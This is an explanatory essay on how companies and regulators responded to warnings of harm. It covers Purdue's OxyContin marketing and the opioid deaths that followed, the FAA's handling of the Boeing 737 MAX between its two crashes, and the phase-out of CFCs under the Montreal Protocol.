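The first published reports of OxyContin abuse appeared in 2000. Purdue's executives told Congress that they had learned of the problem early that year. But federal prosecutors later found 117 notes from sales visits between 1997 and 1999 in which representatives had used the words "crush", "snort" or "street value". So the sales staff were hearing about abuse up to three years before the executives said they learned of it. The notes do not show which executives read them.

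In 2001 the FDA removed the claim about abuse from OxyContin's label. The revision also widened the market for long-term use, according to Alpert and colleagues. In 2003 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) concluded that Purdue's "aggressive, excessive and inappropriate" marketing had made the abuse much worse, as *Pills and the damage done* recounts.

In 2007 Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction, and paid about $600 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser offense and paid $34.5 million. Prosecutors did not have to prove that they personally knew about the false claims, because the law makes senior managers responsible for misbranded drugs. None of the three went to prison. OxyContin stayed on sale, and its annual revenue reached $3.1 billion by 2010.

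In 2010 Purdue replaced the tablet with one that was harder to crush. This reduced OxyContin misuse, but many people who were already dependent switched to heroin. Heroin deaths then grew faster in states where more people had misused OxyContin, as did later deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid that dealers mixed into heroin. If Purdue had made the change in 1996, it might have prevented a great deal of addiction.

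### The states with triplicate forms

Overdose deaths rose for many reasons, so the national figures can't show how much OxyContin contributed. For comparison, Alpert and colleagues used five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) that in 1996 required doctors to write prescriptions for the most tightly controlled drugs on state forms in triplicate. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy another, and the third went to a state agency. All five states had adopted the system years before OxyContin existed, so it was not a response to the drug.

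Purdue held focus groups before the launch and found that doctors in triplicate states disliked the paperwork and the idea of the government checking their decisions. Its consultants advised Purdue to promote OxyContin only in the other states. By 2000, OxyContin distribution per person was more than two and a half times as high in those states. Distribution of hydrocodone, a similar opioid that mostly did not require the forms, was nearly identical in the two groups of states.

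Before OxyContin's launch in 1996, the states that required triplicate prescription forms had higher rates of overdose deaths than the other states, and rates in both groups were rising at about the same pace. Within a few years of the launch, the other states had the higher rates.

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in states without the forms | Increase over the expected rate |
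|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

From these figures, the researchers estimated that if the other states had required the forms when OxyContin was launched, they would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths and 45 percent fewer opioid overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017.

Indiana and Michigan offer a partial test of whether the forms themselves had a lasting effect on how doctors prescribed. Both states had triplicate forms but dropped them in 1994, and their overdose deaths rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never used the forms. The other five triplicate states had also dropped theirs by 2004, but their deaths still grew more slowly. The researchers conclude that Purdue's marketing accounts for most of the difference. The company sent its representatives to the doctors who already prescribed the most opioids,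 so the states it had neglected at first continued to get less attention.

This is good evidence that OxyContin's launch caused many deaths, but the comparison group is only five states, four of them among the largest in the country. The result held when the researchers compared those four with other large states, and no other group of five states had such slow growth in all three periods. The evidence about marketing is weaker because the researchers had no state-by-state figures for the launch years, only payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016, which were 44 to 71 percent higher per person in the states without the forms. They also estimate that OxyContin explains 79 percent of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996, but this is a rough extrapolation and includes later deaths from heroin and fentanyl. They did not measure how much pain the drug relieved.

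### The second guilty plea and the bankruptcy

Purdue pleaded guilty again in November 2020, this time to three felonies covering 2007 to 2017, the decade after its first plea. It had marketed opioids to hundreds of prescribers it had good reason to suspect of writing prescriptions with no legitimate medical purpose, then used their prescriptions to justify asking the DEA for permission to make more. It also misled the agency about its efforts to prevent illegal sales, and paid kickbacks to doctors and an electronic health records company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*.

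Federal judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced Purdue Pharma on April 28, 2026 to a $3.544 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture. The government will collect less than that, because the fine became part of the bankruptcy and Purdue could get credit for up to $1.775 billion of the forfeiture. Arleo said at the hearing, "Your government failed you," according to *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case* (Fox Business, 2026).

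Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. Under a 2021 plan, the Sacklers would have paid $4.3 billion and received lifelong protection from opioid lawsuits. Several states objected, and the Supreme Court rejected the plan in 2024. In November 2025 a judge approved a $7.4 billion settlement with Purdue and the family, and it took effect on May 1, 2026. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026) reports that the Sacklers paid $1.5 billion that day and owe another $1.4 billion by May 2029. Most of the money will go to state and local governments. Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity* puts the share for individual claimants at $865 million.

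Purdue no longer exists. Its successor, Knoa Pharma, belongs to a nonprofit foundation and still makes opioids, but it cannot advertise them, lobby, or pay its staff according to opioid sales. The settlement bars the Sacklers from selling opioids in the United States again. It also requires the publication of more than 30 million company documents, which may show more clearly which executives knew about the abuse and when.

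### A doubtful signal and a harmful business

Merck gained nothing from the heart attacks, since it would have sold at least as much Vioxx if the drug had been harmless. Its fault was choosing the convenient explanation of an ambiguous result and sticking to it for too long. Independent review might well have corrected this. Jüni's team found that Vioxx nearly quadrupled the risk of a heart attack in trials where an outside committee judged the heart events, but found no increase in trials without one.

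Purdue's position was worse than Merck's because the patients who brought in more money, those taking higher doses for longer, were also more likely to become dependent. Merck could have warned people with heart disease and kept a smaller business, but an honest warning from Purdue about long-term use would have threatened the market it had developed OxyContin for. More data would probably not have changed Purdue's behavior, since its sales staff were already reporting abuse of the drug.

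### Why withdrawing a drug is harder than refusing one

Missing evidence counts against a company seeking approval for a drug, as it did against Merrell with thalidomide. Once the drug is approved, the burden of proof moves to the company's critics, even though the regulator may be just as uncertain as before. VIGOR had no placebo group, so nobody could yet prove that Vioxx was to blame, and the drug stayed on the market.

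Withdrawal also takes a drug away from people who are using it. Some Vioxx patients' stomachs could not tolerate the older painkillers, and many people with severe pain relied on OxyContin. These patients could complain to the FDA or Congress, whereas nobody knew which heart attacks Vioxx had caused. Patients who have never had a drug are much less likely to protest when a regulator refuses to approve it. The agency may also be reluctant to admit that its approval was a mistake.

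Merck had income to protect while the argument over Vioxx continued, with sales of about $200 million a month at the 2003 rate. The FDA had little power to end the argument. It could start formal proceedings to withdraw an approval, but for most drugs already on sale it could not order a new safety trial or impose a warning, so it had to negotiate the wording of any warning with Merck. Congress gave the FDA the power to do both in 2007, partly because of Vioxx.

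## The Boeing 737 MAX: an aircraft kept flying between two crashes

Whereas the FDA had to negotiate with Merck over Vioxx, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an approved aircraft in a day. It left the Boeing 737 MAX flying after one crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. It grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led the same software to push the nose down. Between the two, the FAA had estimated that about 15 more crashes would occur if Boeing did not fix the software.

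### New engines on a 1960s aircraft

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its competing A320 with engines that burned less fuel, and airlines ordered it in large numbers. A new aircraft would have taken Boeing years longer, so in 2011 it decided to put new engines on the 737 and call the result the MAX.

Boeing also promised airlines that pilots who already flew the older 737 would not need simulator training, which would have taken time and money. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines. Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest if the FAA required simulator training.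 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million on one customer.

Boeing made avoiding simulator training for pilots a design objective. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

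The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them further forward. When the nose was already high, they tended to lift it further. A wing stalls, or loses lift, if the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

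### How MCAS could go wrong

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could bring the nose back up, but MCAS could then activate again. To stop MCAS, they had to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They then had to adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

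In March 2016, the two managers in charge of the MAX program approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speeds, because the aircraft did not yet meet the FAA's requirements for behavior near a stall. Boeing had analyzed what would happen if parts of the system failed, but it did not repeat the analysis for the more powerful version.

Within hours of the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. That August the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours.

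Boeing had also told pilots that an alert would appear when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which more than 80 percent of the fleet did not have. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash. A year after discovering the error, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working.

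### The warnings inside Boeing

| Date | Who | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator | Took more than 10 seconds to react to a false activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing noted it in at least six internal documents |
| December 2015 | An engineer | Asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
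| June 2016 | An engineer, after a test flight | Raised concerns that MCAS had worked against the pilot and that bad sensor data could trigger it | Boeing's test pilots dismissed them |
| June 2016 | Another engineer | Asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem | A colleague thought not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up badly out of trim |
| November 2016 | Forkner | Told a fellow pilot that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators | The FAA first saw the message in October 2019 |
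| June 2018 | Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory | Wrote that production pressure was causing safety problems and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft | The head of the 737 program met him five weeks later, and production kept rising |

In 2015 and 2016, the engineers asked about problems very close to those that later led to the crashes. Pierson wrote about different problems, tired workers and defects in the factory. The sensor that failed on the Lion Air aircraft came from a repair shop in Florida, not from the factory.

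The simulator run was one attempt by one pilot, so it could not show how often airline crews would fail. But the FAA's guidance is based on pilots responding to this kind of failure within four seconds, and the test pilot, a professional, had taken more than twice as long. Boeing could have put more pilots through the same test, but it went on assuming that crews would react in time.

Forkner's other messages show him defending the promise that pilots would not need simulator training. In March 2017 he wrote that Boeing would go "face to face" with any regulator who tried to require it. In June he talked an airline out of using a simulator, and in December he boasted of how much money he had saved Boeing.

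Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly. If this is true, it is a clear case of institutional ignorance, because Boeing had all three facts but they had not reached the man who approved the design.

### Delegated certification

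The FAA authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to check parts of a new airliner's design on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. These employees know the aircraft far better than an outsider could, but they work for the company whose design they are judging. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

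At least four of these employees knew about the 10-second simulator run, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 and the engineer who raised concerns after the test flight were also among them. In 2013 another had agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of a meeting about the plan, presenting MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

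Boeing said the rules did not require it to share the simulator result, and the House staff accepted this. The FAA also made mistakes, communicating poorly among its offices and asking too few questions about a system that could take control of the stabilizer.

### The first weeks after Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished sensor to the Lion Air aircraft. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several of the warnings, but not the use of the switches or the stabilizer's uncommanded movement. The next crew took off without this information. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes.

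Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on November 6, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both told crews to follow the existing procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself, and neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had named MCAS in a draft and then removed the name. It had earlier let Boeing take the name out of the pilots' manuals, and Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator the following August, later explained that using a name missing from the manuals might have confused crews in an emergency.

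His argument has some merit, since the procedure had worked on the flight from Denpasar. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people use automated systems, thought the directive was clearly insufficient. It listed many possible symptoms without explaining how MCAS produced them, and it required no training.

On November 10, after many airlines had asked for more information, Boeing described MCAS in a message to its customers. Most MAX pilots had not known it existed. On November 27, Boeing officials met with the American Airlines pilots' union. One official called MCAS "just a little bit of software" and said a fix might take about six weeks. When the pilots objected that a single failure could trigger MCAS, he answered that the trained pilot was part of the system.

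### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On December 3, 2018, the FAA completed a risk assessment of MCAS. The agency assumed that 4,800 MAXs would eventually be in service and that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation. It also assumed that each crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. It predicted that, without a fix, the fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its life, killing more than 2,900 people, or about 190 per crash.

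If 1 crew in 100 would crash after a false activation, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 false activations. If 1 crew in 10 would crash, the same number of activations would cause about 154 crashes, so the prediction depends heavily on how well crews respond.

The House staff put the life of the fleet at 30 years and calculated that the FAA was predicting a fatal crash every two years. That rate overstates the risk the estimate implied for that winter, because even by March 2019 the fleet had only 387 aircraft, less than a tenth of its planned size. Over 30 years, 4,800 aircraft would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes amount to one per roughly 9,400 aircraft-years. The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019. An average of 400 aircraft flying for eight months would accumulate about 270 aircraft-years, which gives roughly a 3 percent chance of another crash before the fix. Marco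 News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the expected life as 45 years, which would lower the chance to about 2 percent.

A 3 percent chance of killing about 190 people is still a serious risk to accept for a few months of flying. But this figure shows more clearly than the total of 15 how officials could have thought the aircraft safe enough for the time being.

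### Why the FAA let the aircraft fly

At a hearing in December 2019, Dickson said the emergency directive had been enough for the time being and that "immediate aggressive action was being taken", as Aerospace America (2019) reported. He told CNBC that the estimate was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing said its own analysis had agreed with the FAA's, and that an FAA review board had considered the directive and Boeing's bulletin sufficient until the new software was ready.

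Dickson also testified that the FAA had not known the root cause of the crash. He later said in written answers that when the agency issued the directive, it had nonetheless decided that MCAS needed a permanent design change.

It's unclear how many senior officials saw the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said a year later that he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019 he and his colleagues had told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". Like Boeing, he defended keeping the MAX in service on the grounds that its design relied on pilots to intervene.

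The FAA also trusted its methods because they had worked well. In *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), its testimony to Congress after the second crash, the agency credited its data-driven approach with producing the safest air transportation system in the world. U.S. airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in ten years and more than 90 million flights. But older aircraft accounted for most of that record, and the MAX had been in service for only 17 months when the first one crashed.

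### Was the estimate good enough to rely on?

The assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly had little evidence behind it. MCAS had misfired on two consecutive flights of the Lion Air aircraft. The first crew recovered with the help of a third pilot who happened to be aboard, and the second crashed. Fewer than 250 MAXs had been flying, for at most 17 months, so the fleet had lost an aircraft in under 350 aircraft-years. The estimate assumed one loss in about 9,400 aircraft-years from then on. Crews now had the directive, but unless the first crash was very bad luck, it would have had to make the MAX about 27 times safer for the estimate to be right.

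On December 17, Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the redesign, and that its simulator tests had not covered the combination of failures that set off MCAS. Boeing considered none of this a violation of FAA rules, and an FAA review agreed in early 2019. But the disclosure made it harder to defend the assumption that ordinary crews could cope, because the FAA now knew that Boeing had not properly tested it.

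Testing a few dozen airline crews in a simulator would probably have shown within weeks whether the assumption was right. The FAA could also have named MCAS in a new directive, required training, or stopped deliveries until the fix was ready. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the crashes. Whether to ground the fleet on December 3 was debatable, but leaving the assumption untested after December 17 is hard to defend, even without hindsight.

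Meanwhile, Boeing argued for as little pilot training as possible. On January 30, 2019, it proposed that pilots only read printed material about the revised MCAS. The FAA replied on March 1 that this might not be enough.

### The second crash and the grounding

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. One of its sensors began giving false readings soon after takeoff, and MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. The crew cut the power to the stabilizer, as the directive instructed. But they had left the engines near takeoff power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

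China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. The FAA said at first that it lacked the data to justify a grounding. In effect, it put the burden of proof on those who thought the aircraft was dangerous, while the other regulators wanted evidence that it was safe. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites unofficial industry estimates that the MAX had by then had roughly two fatal crashes per million flights, compared with one per 10 million for the previous 737.

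The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The House staff thought this made matters worse, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in five months. During the investigation, Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, had objected that the committee had not yet heard from the officials in charge while the FAA was certifying the MAX.

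Dickson said that the certification system was "not broken" but would not be good enough in the future. According to the FAA, its review of the flight control system took 20 months, and this time it delegated none of the work to Boeing. The MAX returned to service in late 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading, and pilots must train in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS.

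### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance with anti-fraud laws. The charge concerned what Boeing had told the FAA, not the deaths. Prosecutors charged only one person, Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department was two days from expiring in January 2024 when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. That May the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor, who had written that Boeing's crime might be the "deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", rejected the plea deal.

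Under the Trump administration, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea in May 2025. According to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), Boeing agreed to pay another $444.5 million to the victims' families and a $243.6 million fine, and to spend $455 million on safety and compliance. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company. O'Connor thought the deal did not hold Boeing sufficiently accountable, but he dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse.

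Some of the families appealed, saying that prosecutors had not properly consulted them. Boeing's lawyer told the court that the company "deeply regrets" the crashes and that more than 60 other families supported the deal (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). The court ruled against the families on March 31, 2026. Their lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now said it came too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

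Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction for the crashes, though civil claims have continued. In August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

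## CFCs and the ozone layer: a warning acted on in part, then in full

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer. Nobody could yet point to a victim or any missing ozone, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans within four years. The FAA, by contrast, left the 737 MAX in service after a crash had killed 189 people. A worldwide agreement to cut CFCs came in 1987, and the decision to eliminate them followed in 1990.

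### Why CFCs seemed safe

Household refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulfur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who had already developed General Motors' lead additive for gasoline, began looking for something safer. He chose CFCs, small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that do not corrode metal. They also do not burn and are barely toxic, which he demonstrated in 1930 by inhaling a lungful of one and blowing out a candle with it.

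CFCs, which DuPont sold as Freon, had 15 percent of the refrigerant market by 1938. They were also ideal for spray cans, and by 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC aerosols a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

CFCs did improve safety, and Midgley had checked for the dangers known at the time, which did not yet include damage to ozone. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air even over the remote Atlantic. The total amount in the air was about as much as industry had ever made, so almost nothing was removing them. Lovelock saw no conceivable hazard in this.

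### The 1974 warning

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where the CFCs would end up. Rain does not wash them out because they hardly dissolve in water, and sunlight near the ground cannot break them apart. They therefore drift upward for decades. At 20 to 40 kilometers, they meet ultraviolet light energetic enough to knock off a chlorine atom, which then reacts with ozone (O₃):

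Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The two steps turn an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine atom free to repeat the cycle. One chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to Columbia University. Reactions with methane can stop the cycle by turning the chlorine into hydrogen chloride, but other reactions can release the chlorine again. The process ends for good only when the chlorine sinks to the lower atmosphere, where rain removes it. Ozone protects people by absorbing ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

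Molina and Rowland calculated that the two main CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the air. If production stays constant, a gas builds up until the air holds about as many years' worth of output as the gas lasts. In 1974 the air held only about five years' worth, so they expected concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times the 1974 level even if production stopped growing. American production had been growing by 8.7 percent a year, which doubles it about every eight years.

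The warning was theoretical. Molina and Rowland had measured how CFCs absorb ultraviolet light, but not any loss of ozone. They acknowledged that they did not know exactly how fast gases rise through the stratosphere. They wrote that essentially nothing was known about reactions on the surfaces of particles there, a gap that later proved to be the most important.

Waiting to measure ozone loss before acting would have been harmful, because CFCs already released would keep rising into the stratosphere for years after production stopped, and the ozone would then take decades to recover. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* concludes that instruments as good as today's satellites could have detected human damage by the late 1950s, caused mainly by the solvent carbon tetrachloride. Scientists did not report losses in the upper stratosphere until the late 1980s.

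### DuPont's promise and the industry's attacks

DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health, and it repeated the promise in full-page newspaper advertisements in 1975. Robert Kehoe had promised much the same about leaded gasoline half a century earlier. By the time critics of CFCs could provide such evidence, much of the damage had become unavoidable.

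Some of the industry's attacks were crude. A trade magazine suggested that the campaign against CFCs might be the work of Soviet intelligence, and the industry sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British scientist who dismissed the theory as a scare story. Manufacturers also pointed out that volcanoes emit chlorine, but rain removes most of it before it reaches the stratosphere.

Other objections were reasonable. In 1974 nobody had detected chlorine monoxide (ClO), the compound formed in the first step of the cycle, in the stratosphere. Balloon flights that began in 1976 found it. That same year, Rowland and Molina found that another compound, chlorine nitrate, locked up more chlorine than they had assumed, which for a while greatly reduced the predicted ozone loss. The manufacturers paid for serious research, much of which eventually supported the theory.

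### The aerosol ban

In September 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that if CFC releases continued at the 1973 rate, the world would eventually lose about 7 percent of its ozone, with a range of 2 to 20 percent. It thought some regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but that the government could wait up to two years for better measurements. *The New York Times* reported that scientists backed curbs on aerosols, while *The Washington Post* reported that they opposed a ban.

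Government officials decided not to wait for proof. Russell Peterson, a former DuPont executive who chaired the White House Council on Environmental Quality, said that chemicals "are not innocent until proven guilty". In 1977 Congress allowed the EPA to act on dangers to the ozone layer that it could "reasonably" anticipate. The United States banned nonessential CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them.

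The ban was relatively easy. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could replace the CFCs with cheap hydrocarbons such as butane, or sell pumps and roll-on deodorants instead. Consumers had already cut their purchases of aerosols by more than half. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents, where CFCs were harder to replace.

### Falling forecasts and the stall

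In 1980 the EPA proposed limiting total CFC production. Manufacturers and users formed a lobbying group against the limit, and the Reagan administration, which took office the next year, let the proposal lapse. The National Academy's estimates of the eventual loss also fell:

| Year of report | Predicted eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7% (range 2–20%) |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
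| 1984 | 2–4% |

DuPont had spent several years looking for substitutes but cut the work back sharply around 1981. The candidates cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs stayed legal. World CFC production fell after the aerosol bans but was close to its 1974 peak again by 1987.

The fall in predicted ozone loss to 2 to 4 percent was a fair reason to treat the problem as less urgent, but an estimate that had more than doubled in three years and then fallen by about four-fifths in the next five could easily change again. All four estimates also left out the reactions on particles that Molina and Rowland had flagged in 1974. Continuing the research on substitutes would have been an inexpensive precaution.

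### The Antarctic hole

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. No model had predicted such a large loss. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. Reanalysis of the satellite data showed that the loss covered the whole continent.

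Ozone is measured in Dobson units. A reading of 100 means that all the ozone overhead would form a layer 1 millimeter thick at ground-level pressure and 0°C. Scientists had not seen a reading below 220 before 1979. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) gives the lowest reading as 194 in 1979, 154 in 1983, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

The missing reactions take place on the surfaces of cloud particles that form in the very cold stratosphere during the Antarctic winter. They convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that sunlight can break apart in spring. At first, some scientists attributed the ozone hole to air currents or the solar cycle instead. In August and September 1987, measurements from research aircraft flown into the hole showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, and most of these scientists accepted this evidence as decisive.

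### The Montreal Protocol and DuPont's change of position

Governments had agreed in Vienna in March 1985 to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer, but set no limits on CFCs. On September 16, 1987, they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten extra years. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and it required regular reviews of the evidence so that members could tighten the limits.

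Negotiators had chosen not to consider the Antarctic ozone hole because its cause was still in dispute, and the results of the aircraft flights came out only after the negotiations ended. The treaty was therefore still partly a response to a forecast of ozone loss.

In early 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of its promise. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on March 4 that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On March 15 a NASA-organized panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone over the populated middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

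DuPont kept its promise 13 years after the advertisements, though it was still making some CFCs in 1995. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Two years later they moved the deadline up to 1996, but developing countries had until 2010.

### Why it worked

Scientific consensus, the most common explanation for the Protocol's success, fits the 1990 agreement better than the earlier steps. By 1990, scientists had measured the ozone losses and explained the hole. But the United States banned CFC aerosols when the predicted loss ranged from 2 to 20 percent, and governments agreed in 1987 to halve CFCs while the cause of the hole was still in dispute. Shared assessments probably helped in 1987 by giving negotiators a common set of forecasts, but those forecasts did not require a cut of 50 percent.

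The availability of substitutes likewise explains the aerosol ban better than it explains the treaty. In 1987 nobody was selling a good replacement for CFCs in refrigerators or car air conditioners. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Once the treaty created that market, substitutes came faster than most people expected. Electronics companies, which had called CFC solvents essential, found they could clean many circuit boards with water or redesign their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning.

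DuPont probably expected the United States to regulate CFCs anyway, partly because environmentalists had sued the EPA, and supported the treaty so that its foreign competitors would be bound too. A more cynical theory, which European manufacturers suspected at the time, is that DuPont wanted to make money from patented substitutes. It did stand to gain, since it could charge more for the new chemicals and had a larger research budget than most competitors. But a company planning to profit from a ban would hardly have cut its work on substitutes in 1981, or had its chairman argue against deep reductions three weeks before reversing its position.

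The small number of CFC producers made the treaty much easier to enforce, but tetraethyl lead, the gasoline additive, had even fewer producers and was sold until 2021. The companies' dependence on the product seems more important. CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, while the Ethyl Corporation had been founded to sell tetraethyl lead.

Strong evidence supports American diplomacy as an explanation for the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The European Community made more CFCs than the United States and at first wanted only a cap on production capacity. The United States had already given up most CFC aerosols and wanted others to do the same. Its negotiators, led by Richard Benedick, pushed to eliminate nearly all CFCs, while bills in Congress would have restricted imports from countries that did not act. The resulting 50 percent cut was a compromise between the two positions.

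Fear of skin cancer helps explain why the United States pushed so hard for the treaty. The EPA estimated the treaty's benefits to Americans at more than $3.5 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, and its costs at about $21 billion. Even if the estimate of the benefits was 100 times too high, they would have exceeded the costs. Fear also led consumers to give up aerosols before any national law required them to. Some of Reagan's officials still opposed the treaty, and newspapers reported that his interior secretary had suggested hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan, who had himself had skin cancers removed, sided with the negotiators.

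Each stage had different causes. Worried consumers and cheap substitutes made the first ban possible, while American pressure did more to produce the treaty. Measured ozone losses then helped turn the treaty's 50 percent cut into a phase-out.

### How much harm it prevented

Researchers estimate the avoided harm by simulating a world without the treaty. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modeled an atmosphere in which ozone-depleting chemicals kept increasing by 3 percent a year, and found that it would lose about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. To estimate skin cancer cases, other researchers calculate how much more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, then combine this with population forecasts and the observed relationship between exposure and the disease. With this method, the EPA estimated in 2020 that the treaty and its later amendments would prevent about 443 million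 skin cancers and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

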